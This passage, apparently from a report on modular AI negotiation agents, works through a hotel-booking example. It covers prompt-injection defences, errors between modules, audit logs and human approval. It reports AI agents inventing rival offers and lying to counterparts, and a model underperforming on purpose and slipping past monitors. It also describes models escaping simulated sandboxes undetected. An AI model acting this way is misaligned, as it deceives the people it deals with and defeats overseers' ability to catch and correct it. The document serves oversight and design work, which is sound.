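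Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for untrusted text becoming trusted when it passes from one agent to another. A hotel-booking agent would have this weakness if one of its modules asked a separate payment agent to "book on these terms" and pasted the hotel's wording into the request.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries the written instruction, which can contain only trusted text. The other carries values from outside sources, which the receiving agent's program can use without its privileged model reading them. The researchers extended AgentDojo to groups of agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small drop from 0.2% to 0.0% could still matter, because a benchmark average may understate the danger from a counterpart that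 has worked out how an agent's parts pass text to each other.

Agents protected by multi-CaMeL completed their tasks less successfully. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop as modest for the strongest models and generally larger for weaker ones, which have more trouble working within the restrictions. The drop could be larger in haggling, where unforeseen offers are common.

The researchers also ran these tests without any security policies on values, so the results show how well CaMeL protects the choice and order of an agent's actions, but not how well it protects the prices and account numbers those actions use.

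### A false offer can pass every check

Suppose the hotel writes, "$990 with breakfast, and it's our last room," but it has a dozen empty rooms and would accept $910. The quarantined model correctly extracts a total of $990, breakfast included, and one room left. The message contains no hidden instruction, and every value fits the schema.

The client's program might reasonably include a rule to accept any total up to the ceiling if only one room is left. The false claim triggers that rule, and the client pays $990. The buyer that conceded slowly in the earlier example paid $938, so the lie costs the client $52. CaMeL worked as designed, because the agent took only steps that the client's program allowed, but the program relied on the hotel's false claim.

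The developer could remove the rule, but then the client may lose the room when such a claim is true. A better fix is for the agent to check the claim against a source the hotel doesn't control, such as another booking site that shows availability. But the agent has no way to confirm other claims, such as that another guest has offered $980 or that the sales desk "can't go below $960".

Code can limit how much unverified claims like these change the price. For example, the planner could let such a claim raise its next offer by no more than $10. In round 6 of the slow schedule, the agent would then offer $882 instead of $872. The client might lose the room if the hotel is telling the truth, but a lie would gain the hotel at most $10 in that round. A model that reads the claim directly and sets its own price has no such cap.

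False descriptions are even harder to guard against. The hotel can promise a quiet room in its messages and on its booking form, then give the client one above a nightclub. The commitment check approves the payment because the form matches the agreed terms. A record of the broken promise helps only with future bookings.

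## What goes wrong between modules that each work?

The client can get a bad deal even from an honest hotel. During one negotiation, the agent's modules pass prices, terms and plans to one another dozens of times, and a mistake at any step can end up in the contract. A bad deal can also happen when every module does what its developer specified but something important goes unchecked.

### How small error rates add up

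Suppose the parser, memory, planner, prompt builder and generator each work correctly on 99% of turns. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get a single turn right is 0.99^5, or about 95%. A ten-turn negotiation has 50 such steps, so about 40% of these negotiations (1 − 0.99^50) would contain at least one error. For 95% of them to be free of errors, each module would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

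Real rates will differ from this because some errors, such as a clumsy sentence, do no harm, while others persist. For example, if the parser drops the breakfast condition in the second turn, every later turn starts from the wrong total, even if no module makes another mistake. If checks in code catch 80% of errors before they do damage, each module's effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and about 90% of negotiations finish without an uncaught error.

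The errors also aren't independent, since one confusing message can mislead every module that runs on the same model. Errors therefore cluster, which leaves more negotiations with none but makes a model much less useful for reviewing another model's work. Suppose the planner makes a bad decision in 100 of 10,000 bookings, and a reviewing model normally overlooks 1% of bad decisions. One bad decision gets through if the two fail independently, but about 50 get through if the reviewer shares the planner's mistake half the time.

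Studies of other tasks suggest that models share many of their mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. For two different models it was 0.591. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent answers that n correlated ones are worth:

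n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Thirty answers from one model count as only about 1.1 independent answers: 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), where 0.906 is the correlation between answers. By the same formula, a planner and a reviewer count as 1.05 independent judges if they run on the same model and 1.26 if they run on different models. Using a different model for the reviewer therefore helps, but the pair still falls well short of two independent judges.

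Voting doesn't solve the problem either, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Using more accurate models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

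None of these studies involved negotiation. A reviewer that answers a narrower question than the planner, such as whether a form mentions a cancellation fee, may well fail on different inputs than the planner does. Code that compares two numbers doesn't share a model's misconceptions, but it will still approve a wrong number if both records contain it.

### When correct parts disagree

A decision can contradict the reasoning behind it, even when one model writes both. In the bargaining games of *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 negotiations. In 11 of those cases, it wrote in its explanation that it should reject the offer. One buyer valued an item at $41.40 and tried to accept a price of $55, even though it calculated a loss of $13.60 in its private explanation and concluded that it should reject. A safeguard in code blocked all 13 deals.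 The same contradiction can occur between modules if a planner decides to refuse an offer but the generator words the refusal as an acceptance.

Two modules can also work from different versions of the talks. Suppose the planner chooses to offer $930 and memory records the offer at once, but the message fails to send. The hotel doesn't write because it is still waiting for an answer. The agent's record shows that the hotel hasn't responded to $930, so an hour later the planner raises the offer to $945, and the hotel accepts. If the hotel would have accepted $930, the client has lost $15. To prevent this, memory should record an offer as sent only after the mail or messaging software confirms delivery. Code can also number each version of the terms and reject any move that the planner based on an old one.

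Plans go out of date in the same way. Kong and colleagues' TACTIC agent uses one plan for several counteroffers instead of resetting its priorities each turn. This keeps the agent consistent, but if the hotel changes its terms halfway through, the generator could keep arguing for a plan that no longer makes sense.

A third problem arises when one module treats another's estimate as fact. Suppose the opponent model estimates from the hotel's concessions that the hotel's floor is probably around $930. If memory stores this as "floor: $930", the planner has no basis for trying a lower price, and the client pays up to $20 more than necessary.

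Another negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* shows how such a guess can start. A seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of $22.40, and a buyer run by GPT-5.1 valued the item at $26.60. The buyer offered $25. The seller's private explanation noted that this would bring a profit of $2.60, but its message said that $25 was below its cost. The buyer then reasoned that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and raised its offer to $26. The seller refused, and the talks ended without a deal, though one would have benefited both. The researchers caution that this case doesn't prove that the false claim changed the buyer's behaviour, or that the seller intended to deceive. The buyer's reasoning marked the estimate as uncertain with the word "likely", which a record with only a number field would drop.

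Models also invent values instead of reporting that information is missing. Research cited in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calls this "over-helpfulness". If the hotel's message doesn't mention breakfast, a parser might enter "included" because the earlier packages had it. A developer can reduce the damage by storing a status with each value, such as "stated by the hotel", "inferred" or "confirmed in writing". The commitment check can then reject inferred values.

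### A cheap room with no refund

A check can also work as designed but test too little. Suppose the client asked for free cancellation, and the hotel sells the same room with breakfast for $955 with free cancellation or $925 without. The hotel has offered $955, and the agent has asked for $925. The hotel replies, "We can do $925 on our saver rate, breakfast included."

| Module | What it does | Why it passes its own test |
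|---|---|---|
| Parser | Stores "offer, $925, breakfast included" | Every field is right, and there is no field for cancellation |
| Planner | Accepts | The offer is as good as the agent's own last offer |
| Generator | Writes "We accept $925" | The move and the price match the plan |
| Commitment check | Approves the payment | The total is below $1,000, and the dates and payee are right |

The client has saved $30 and lost the right to a refund. If the client cancels with probability p, the flexible room costs $955 × (1 − p) on average, while the saver room always costs $925. The two costs are equal when p is about 3%. If p is 10%, the flexible room costs $859.50 on average, which is $65.50 less than the saver room.

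The 99% calculation doesn't capture this kind of failure. Each module meets its own standard, yet the deal goes wrong every time the hotel offers both rates. Hotels charge less for rooms that guests can't cancel, so a planner that looks for the lowest price will tend to pick them, and a better bargainer may find them more often. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that interactions between agents can create failures that the individual agents don't have.

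Comparing the booking form with the agent's record may not help, because code that compares only the recorded fields will find no difference if the record has no cancellation field. The check needs its own list of the client's required terms, and it should block the payment if the form omits any of them. Kong's team built a checker that confirms the parties, the type of term, the permitted values and the match with the agent's plan. It deliberately doesn't assess whether a valid deal is a poor one, so a similar checker would approve the saver rate unless the plan included free cancellation.

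It would also be hard to blame one module for the booking, because the parser lacked a field, the planner compared only prices, and the check had no rule about refunds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends using failure labels as evidence for debugging rather than as proof of a single cause, since several causes often interact.

### A lie that no module planned

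Suppose the planner returns "counteroffer $925, use leverage", which is a reasonable tactic and contains no false statement. The generator has to write a persuasive message, but its prompt contains no actual leverage, so it invents an $880 offer from another hotel. Nothing in the prompt contradicts this claim. The planner never receives the finished message, and the price check confirms that the agent is offering $925, so the agent lies to the hotel although nobody instructed any module to lie.

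The lie can then mislead the agent itself. Memory stores the message, and a later summary may record that the client has an $880 offer elsewhere. The planner might then reject any price above $880. The hotel's floor is $910, so the client would lose the room because of an alternative that doesn't exist.

Negotiation agents make false claims fairly often. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios from business-school negotiation courses and used a language model to judge their honesty. Lie rates were 11.3% for Grok-4, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Rates were often higher when the two sides negotiated only over price. For o4-mini, the rate was 6.4% in negotiations with several issues and 46.8% when price was the only one. *PieArena* suggests that arguments about price rely on things the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and outside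 quotes, and a hotel agent uses these same arguments.

The researchers also ran each model with two extra modules, one to track the state of the talks and one to plan. Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate fell from 26.8% to 19.1%, but GPT-4.1's rose from 32.9% to 45.7%. Adding these modules can therefore make an agent more or less honest, depending on the model. The experiment didn't test the leverage example directly, because it didn't hide facts from the part that wrote the messages. Running the same agent with and without that restriction and counting its false claims would be a more direct test.

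*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to improve bargaining results made negotiators stronger but less honest. In PieArena, agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains. A developer who selects a generator only by the prices it achieves may therefore unintentionally select for lying.

One remedy is for the planner to send facts instead of tactics. It could pass on "counteroffer $925; you may say that the client can book today", and mention a rival offer only if memory contains a real one. The wording template in *TERMS-Bench* instructs the model not to introduce new information, but the model may not follow that instruction.

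A check on the finished message is a useful backup. Code can block any dollar amount that isn't in the agent's records, which would catch the $880 but not "we have a better offer elsewhere". For claims without numbers, a developer could adapt the scoring rules from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of how agents treat customers. Its judge lists every factual claim and compares each with the known facts. An invented fee, deadline or approval step counts as false even if the agent phrases it politely. The rules don't count omissions or persistent steering as lies, so a message can pass and still mislead. If the judge runs on the same model as the generator, it may also make the same mistakes.

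### Twelve ways for harm to spread

In their 2026 survey of agentic commerce, Mao and colleagues tried to map how trouble in one part of an agent causes harm in another. They listed eight layers of an autonomous financial agent: reasoning, tools, custody of money and keys, protocols between agents, settlement, data feeds, identity and legal compliance. They then checked all 56 ordered pairs of layers for ways that a compromise of one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's own defences. They kept the paths with direct evidence and grouped recurring paths that had no name into broader categories, which left 12.

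The survey counts a work as direct evidence if it reports a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment.

| Path | What happens | Works listed as direct evidence | The survey's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text triggers a signed payment | 3 | Immediate risk |
| Tool to reasoning | False data leads to a bad decision | 3 | Immediate risk |
| Tool to transaction | A tool alters the payment after a sound decision | 3 | Immediate risk |
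| Supply chain to integrity | A tampered plugin changes transactions | 2 | Immediate risk |
| Data feed to position | Small distortions add up over time | 2 | Slow, hard to detect |
| Negotiation to compliance | Split payments avoid reporting thresholds | 1 | Slow, hard to detect |
| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest evaluators release money held until delivery | 2 | Slow, hard to detect; also called speculative |
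| Agent to market | One agent exploits another's biases | 2 | Not singled out |
| Prompt to key | Injected text gets past the protection of the signing key | 1 | Not singled out |
| Identity to market | Fake identities gain trust and manipulate prices | 1 | Not singled out |
| Model to authorisation | A hidden backdoor in the model defeats a spending check | 1 | Speculative |
| Regulation to integrity | A legal gap allows money laundering | 1 | Speculative |

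The counts overstate the evidence. Judging by their titles, the two works listed for distorted data feeds are about analysing company news and analyst reports, not manipulating a feed. The one work listed for both negotiation to compliance and regulation to integrity describes an e-commerce chatbot. Both works listed for collusion to escrow are specifications, which show that a design relies on evaluators but not that anyone has bribed one. The "speculative" label is also applied inconsistently. Collusion to escrow is labelled speculative with two direct works, while negotiation to compliance, prompt to key, and identity to market are not, though each has only one.

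The evidence looks strongest for the first three paths, partly because earlier research on prompt injection and tool faults also supports them. The others are more useful as a list of things to test. The sorting seems reasonably consistent, because two people who independently labelled the start and end layers in a sample of 30 entries mostly agreed. But only 17 of those entries had complete labels from both.

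The survey is about attacks, but accidents can follow the same paths. The faulty price feed that listed similar rooms at $1,200 follows the tool-to-reasoning path, and the remedy is to compare several sources. A payment tool that changes the payee after the agent has made a sound decision follows the tool-to-transaction path, and better data won't prevent that. A feed can also drift slowly. If it overstates room prices by another $5 every week, no single change looks suspicious, but after ten weeks the agent's estimate of a fair price is $50 too high.

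### Do teams of agents fail more than single agents?

Much of the evidence on divided work comes from teams of language-model agents that share a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The study used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave every design the same computing budget, and tested 260 combinations.

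Using a team instead of a single agent lowered performance by 0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely by task. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a game that requires crafting items step by step, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. In one example, the coordinator had one agent find a recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the item, although only the crafting needed to be a separate job. Comparing offers from ten hotels is easier to divide among agents than haggling with one hotel, which is probably more like the crafting game because each offer depends on the last reply.

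In the study, agents that worked separately and only combined their answers amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator that checked their work. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records, not from final results. The separate agents failed 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single agent's failure rate of 53.4%. Teams with a coordinator failed 53.7%.

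The coordinator did make agents less likely to leave out established facts, a fault that matters in negotiation. They did so in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But in a hybrid design, where agents also talked directly to one another, coordination failed in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% with the coordinator alone. Checking what passes between modules seems useful, while adding more routes for messages can create new errors.

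An earlier study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined why such teams fail. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), it covered seven popular frameworks and more than 200 tasks, and gains over single agents were often minimal. The study found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: unclear roles and specifications, poor communication between agents, and weak checking of the result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the second group includes failures in which agents' records of the current state no longer match, as with the unsent $930 offer. Cemri's team also found that changing prompts wasn't enough to fix these failures and that the design needed deeper changes. Newer models may make some of the failures less common, but a stronger model can't supply a term that another module never passed on.

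These teams differ from a modular negotiation agent, which can use ordinary code for several of its parts. PieArena is a closer comparison because it tested each model with and without added tracking and planning modules. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, the modules raised the total value of their deals from 80.0% to 90.3% of the maximum. GPT-5 already reached 96.0% without the modules and didn't improve significantly with them.

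The same modules caused new errors in some weaker models. In negotiations with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct calculations fell from 80.0% to 56.8%. GPT-4.1's rate of accepting deals worse than its outside option rose from 2.2% to 7.0%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes and plans gave the models too much text to handle while doing the sums. A developer can avoid this problem by having code do the sums and sending the model only the result.

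## What can a human overseer see and stop?

Someone who read the hotel's booking form before the payment could have noticed that the room was non-refundable, but this was not visible to a client who saw only "booked, $925". To stop a mistake like this, an overseer needs the agent to record the relevant details and needs to see them while there is still time to act.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides AI oversight into auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A negotiation agent's records are useful for all three.

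### What each record proves

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's original message | What the hotel wrote | Whether it was true |
| Parsed offer | What the later modules worked from | Whether the parser read the message correctly |
| Retrieved memories | What the search returned | Whether they were true, and whether the model used them |
| Full prompt | All the text the model received at that step | Which parts of it affected the answer |
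| Plan | What the planner passed on | Why the planner chose it |
| Sent message, with delivery receipt | What the hotel received | Whether its claims had any basis |
| Tool call and result | What the agent requested, and what the tool reported | Whether the money really moved |

An overseer can see most faults only by comparing two records. In the non-refundable booking, the hotel's message mentioned a "saver rate" and the parsed offer had no cancellation field. Each record looks normal alone, but together they show that the term was lost when the message was parsed. For the fault in the last row, the second record has to come from outside the agent, such as the bank's statement.

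Ordinary code should write the log as events happen, and the agent's models should have no way to edit it. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one, the hashes will no longer match after a later deletion or change. The log needs the full text of each prompt and the exact model version, because a template's name doesn't show what the model received that day. The log also contains the client's ceiling, so the developer has to restrict who can read it.

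A ten-turn negotiation with these seven records per turn produces 70 entries. At 1,000 negotiations a day, the total is 70,000 entries a day, so code has to select the ones people read.

### A plan doesn't prove a reason

Suppose the planner is a language model and writes "Accept $990 because it's the last room and similar rooms cost more." The log proves that the generator received this plan, but not that the model chose to accept for those reasons. The $1,050 list price or the hotel's friendly tone may have influenced it instead.

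A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often made up a justification. These models are old, and the measure may be too strict. According to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't name it. For some models, other measures rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

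An overseer can test whether a stated reason affected the planner's decision without trusting the planner's explanation. The logged prompt contains the hotel's claim that only one room is left, so the overseer can run the planner 20 times with that sentence and 20 times without it. If the planner accepts $990 in 18 of the runs with the claim and 17 of the runs without it, the claim probably had little effect. This test requires the full prompt, and the provider must still offer the same model. A concession schedule is easier to check, because anyone can put the recorded inputs into the formula and compare the result with the agent's price.

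### Monitoring model reasoning in 2026

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The hotel agent's might include "the client wanted free cancellation, but this rate is cheaper", which would appear in neither the message nor the payment. People can't read this much text at scale. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning.

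OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that the models could barely change their reasoning on request, which makes it harder for them to hide anything from a monitor.

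That had changed by September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

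Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from Astra's system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model. Testers told Astra and other models to change how they wrote their reasoning. When that reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

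OpenAI says its concerns come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. The system card, as quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes tests with and without pressure to evade and reports a decline on OpenAI's standard measures. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. An agent that runs on Astra may therefore misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does.

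Models will probably continue to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two warning signs, which are how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improve the first. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects the trend to continue.

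Astra's architecture worries some outside experts. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that the experts mainly feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Choosing between $925 and $940 is much easier than solving such problems, so a model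 may need no written reasoning to set a price, and an overseer shouldn't count on finding any.

Watching only the actions has limits too. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

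Seeing an agent's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor. In another AISI simulation, described in Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations seem acceptable, and AISI points out that related models may share blind spots. Exame adds that reading the reasoning helped monitors in other published tests. Developers should therefore test whether giving monitors the reasoning helps them review negotiation logs before relying on it.

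Monitoring by the model's provider won't protect the client from most bad deals either. OpenAI now monitors all uses of Astra outside the company that involve tools, but it looks for misaligned behaviour. It would have no reason to flag a non-refundable room at a fair price.

### What participants noticed in Project Deal

A client could instead judge the agent by the deals it makes. Anthropic's Project Deal tested this with 69 employees in its San Francisco office. For a week in December 2025, each employee had a Claude agent that traded their belongings on Slack, with $100 to spend. The agents never consulted their clients during the bargaining or asked them to approve a deal. Anthropic stresses that it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way.

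The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Every agent in this market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions in which no goods were exchanged. One used only Opus agents. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

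| Comparison | Difference with Opus |
|---|---|
| Same item, Opus selling instead of Haiku | $2.68 more for the seller |
| Same item, Opus buying instead of Haiku | $2.45 less for the buyer |
| Deals per participant | About 2 more |
| A lab-grown ruby | Sold for $65 instead of $35 |
| A broken folding bike | Sold for $65 instead of $38 |

The first two rows are averages from a statistical model of all 782 deals in the four markets. The median price was $12, so a gap of about $2.50 is substantial. Part of the gap might come from which deals the agents found, since Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals. The ruby and the bike are Anthropic's examples, and most gaps were much smaller.

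The participants then rated the deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could be due to chance.

The participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear. A 17 to 11 split could easily arise by chance or reflect a modest ability to spot the better result, and 28 people are too few to tell which.

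These participants had more information than most clients, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. The traveller sees only one hotel booking and never learns what a better agent would have paid.

Some faults never appear in a deal. While arranging a free day with a colleague's dog, one Claude agent made up a story about having been busy moving into a new place. The two people still went ahead with the outing. An overseer would have to read the messages to find the false claim, or to catch a hotel agent making up a rival offer.

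### Why $940 could be a good or a bad price

Suppose the traveller learns only that the agent paid $940. That is $60 below the ceiling and $110 below the list price, so it looks like a success. Whether it was depends on the hotel's floor, which the client can't see:

| Hotel's lowest price | Client's gain | Total to divide | Client's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850 | $60 | $150 | 40% |
| $910 | $60 | $90 | 67% |
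| $935 | $60 | $65 | 92% |

The final price also doesn't show whether the agent revealed the ceiling, turned down a better offer or ignored a cheaper hotel. If the agent comes back without a deal, the client can't tell whether it bargained badly or no deal was possible.

Comparing the price with the ceiling can even reward the wrong agent. If the client had set the ceiling at $1,200, the same $940 would count as a $260 saving. Measuring the discount from the list price has a similar flaw, because the hotel can raise that price.

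### Looking beyond the deal rate

A simulation can reveal the missing floor. In TERMS-Bench, the evaluator knows the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude, which are hidden from the agent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark to test 13 language models and three simple concession rules in 1,800 negotiations each. No price suited both sides in a third of those negotiations.

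Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal at least 95% of the time when one was possible. The share of the bargaining zone they captured varied much more. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9%, but captured only 52.3% of the zone on average in its deals. Claude Opus 4.6 had a deal rate of 99.3% and captured 69.9%. With the hotel's $90 zone, Doubao would pay about $953 and Claude about $937, so an overseer who looked only at deal rates would have picked the worse buyer. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, did worse overall than a rule that gives up 1% of its remaining range with every offer.

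The researchers use six main measures, and most need information that a real client doesn't have:

| Measure | What it needs | What an overseer can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bargaining zone, counting failed talks as zero | Both sides' limits | Price compared with similar recent sales |
| Share of the zone in completed deals | Both sides' limits | The same comparison, for completed deals |
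| Deal rate when a deal was possible | Both sides' limits | The overall deal rate |
| Deal rate when no deal was possible | Both sides' limits | A count of deals outside the client's own limit |
| Error in the agent's estimate of the counterpart | The counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and attitude | A comparison of predicted and actual next offers |
| Serious rule violations | The client's limits and the negotiation rules | The same measure |

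Only the last measure carries over directly, and it is worth tracking separately. GLM-5.1 got the best prices in its completed deals, capturing 72.1% of the zone, but committed a serious violation in 1.33% of negotiations. At that rate, a company running 10,000 negotiations would have about 133 with a serious violation. A company that knows its own costs can also count loss-making contracts. In a version of the test with business costs, 32.6% of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed lost money.

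The tests can also help identify which module needs work. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the best possible estimate of the counterpart, and then its actual limit, urgency and attitude. Neither helped GPT-4o-mini much because it mostly failed to act on what it knew, so a developer would do better to replace its planner than to improve its opponent model. Claude Opus 4.7 made up most of its shortfall once it had the actual values.

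All 13 models captured less value when the counterpart's wording gave real clues about its attitude than when it gave few. The researchers suggest that friendly wording led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. An overseer can look for this weakness in a real agent by rerunning logged turns with the same prices but neutral wording.

A company can also use the simulation before it deploys an agent. The company supplies typical, low and high prices for each product, price limits for each category and a short product description. When Zhang and colleagues did this with 831 Amazon products, 11 models ranked in nearly the same order as in the original test (a correlation of 0.90). The simulated counterpart follows the same formulas in both versions, and real sellers may behave differently.

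### Approve, sample or stop?

A client can approve every deal, approve only the large ones, check a sample of deals afterwards or rely on automatic stops. These options roughly match Mao and colleagues' four levels of autonomy, which range from advisory to fully autonomous agents.

| Control | What it misses | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every deal | Poor prices, and terms that the approval screen omits | Offers expire before anyone answers, or deals pile up |
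| Approval above a threshold | Bad deals below the threshold | Small losses repeat thousands of times |
| Sampling afterwards | Rare faults | Harm builds up faster than people review it |
| Automatic stops | Faults that no rule covers | False alarms pile up faster than people can check them |

**Approval of every deal** works for the traveller, who makes one booking and can spend five minutes on it, but much less well for a large buyer. Pactum says its chatbot negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once. Reviewing 2,000 deals at five minutes each would take 167 hours, or about 24 seven-hour working days. Even one approval can be too slow if the hotel holds its price for an hour and the traveller is on a plane.

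People also approve too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated it in a simulated flight task, where some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. On the monitoring task they did worse than people with no aid. A client whose agent has booked 50 good hotels is in a similar position, though the experiment didn't test purchase approvals.

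The design of the approval screen affects whether the client notices a missing term. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "$925 with breakfast, $125 below list", the client will probably approve. Code could instead show the hotel's form next to the client's required terms and mark "free cancellation: missing" in red. The screen should probably leave out the agent's argument for the deal, at least until the client has seen the terms. Even this screen can't show whether $925 was the best available price.

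**Approval above a threshold** saves time but can send the wrong deals to a person. If the traveller wants to approve anything above $950, the refundable $955 room goes to them for review and the non-refundable $925 room doesn't. An agent or a seller can also avoid review by splitting one purchase into two below the threshold. The threshold also misses small losses that add up. A buyer who overpays by $2.45 on each of 10,000 items loses $24,500 without triggering a review.

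Better triggers use something other than price, such as a missing term, a new payee, a limit that changed during the talks or a decision that relied on an unverified claim. Code can check all of these if the log contains them.

Reviewing a random sample of completed deals scales better than reviewing every deal, because the sample size needed barely depends on the number of deals. If 1% of deals are bad, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^100), and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance, whether the company makes 10,000 deals or a million. If only 0.1% are bad, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a bad deal, which requires seeing the full log as well as the price.

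Sampling usually can't undo the harm. If a company makes 1,000 deals a day with an error rate of 1% and reviews a sample every week, it may make 70 bad deals before anyone looks. Sampling is still the best of the four for learning how often the agent fails, provided the company picks the deals at random. If reviewers look only at complaints, they'll miss every client who, like the participants in Project Deal, didn't know they had done badly.

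**Automatic stops** act as fast as the agent. The commitment check is one, and others can detect patterns across deals, such as twenty bookings in a minute or total spending above a daily limit. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger either an automated safeguard or a human review. Breaking a hard rule, such as by naming the wrong payee, should block the deal outright. Weaker signs can go to a person, but if a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 deals and only 10 of those are bad, reviewers will see 19 false alarms for every real problem and may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

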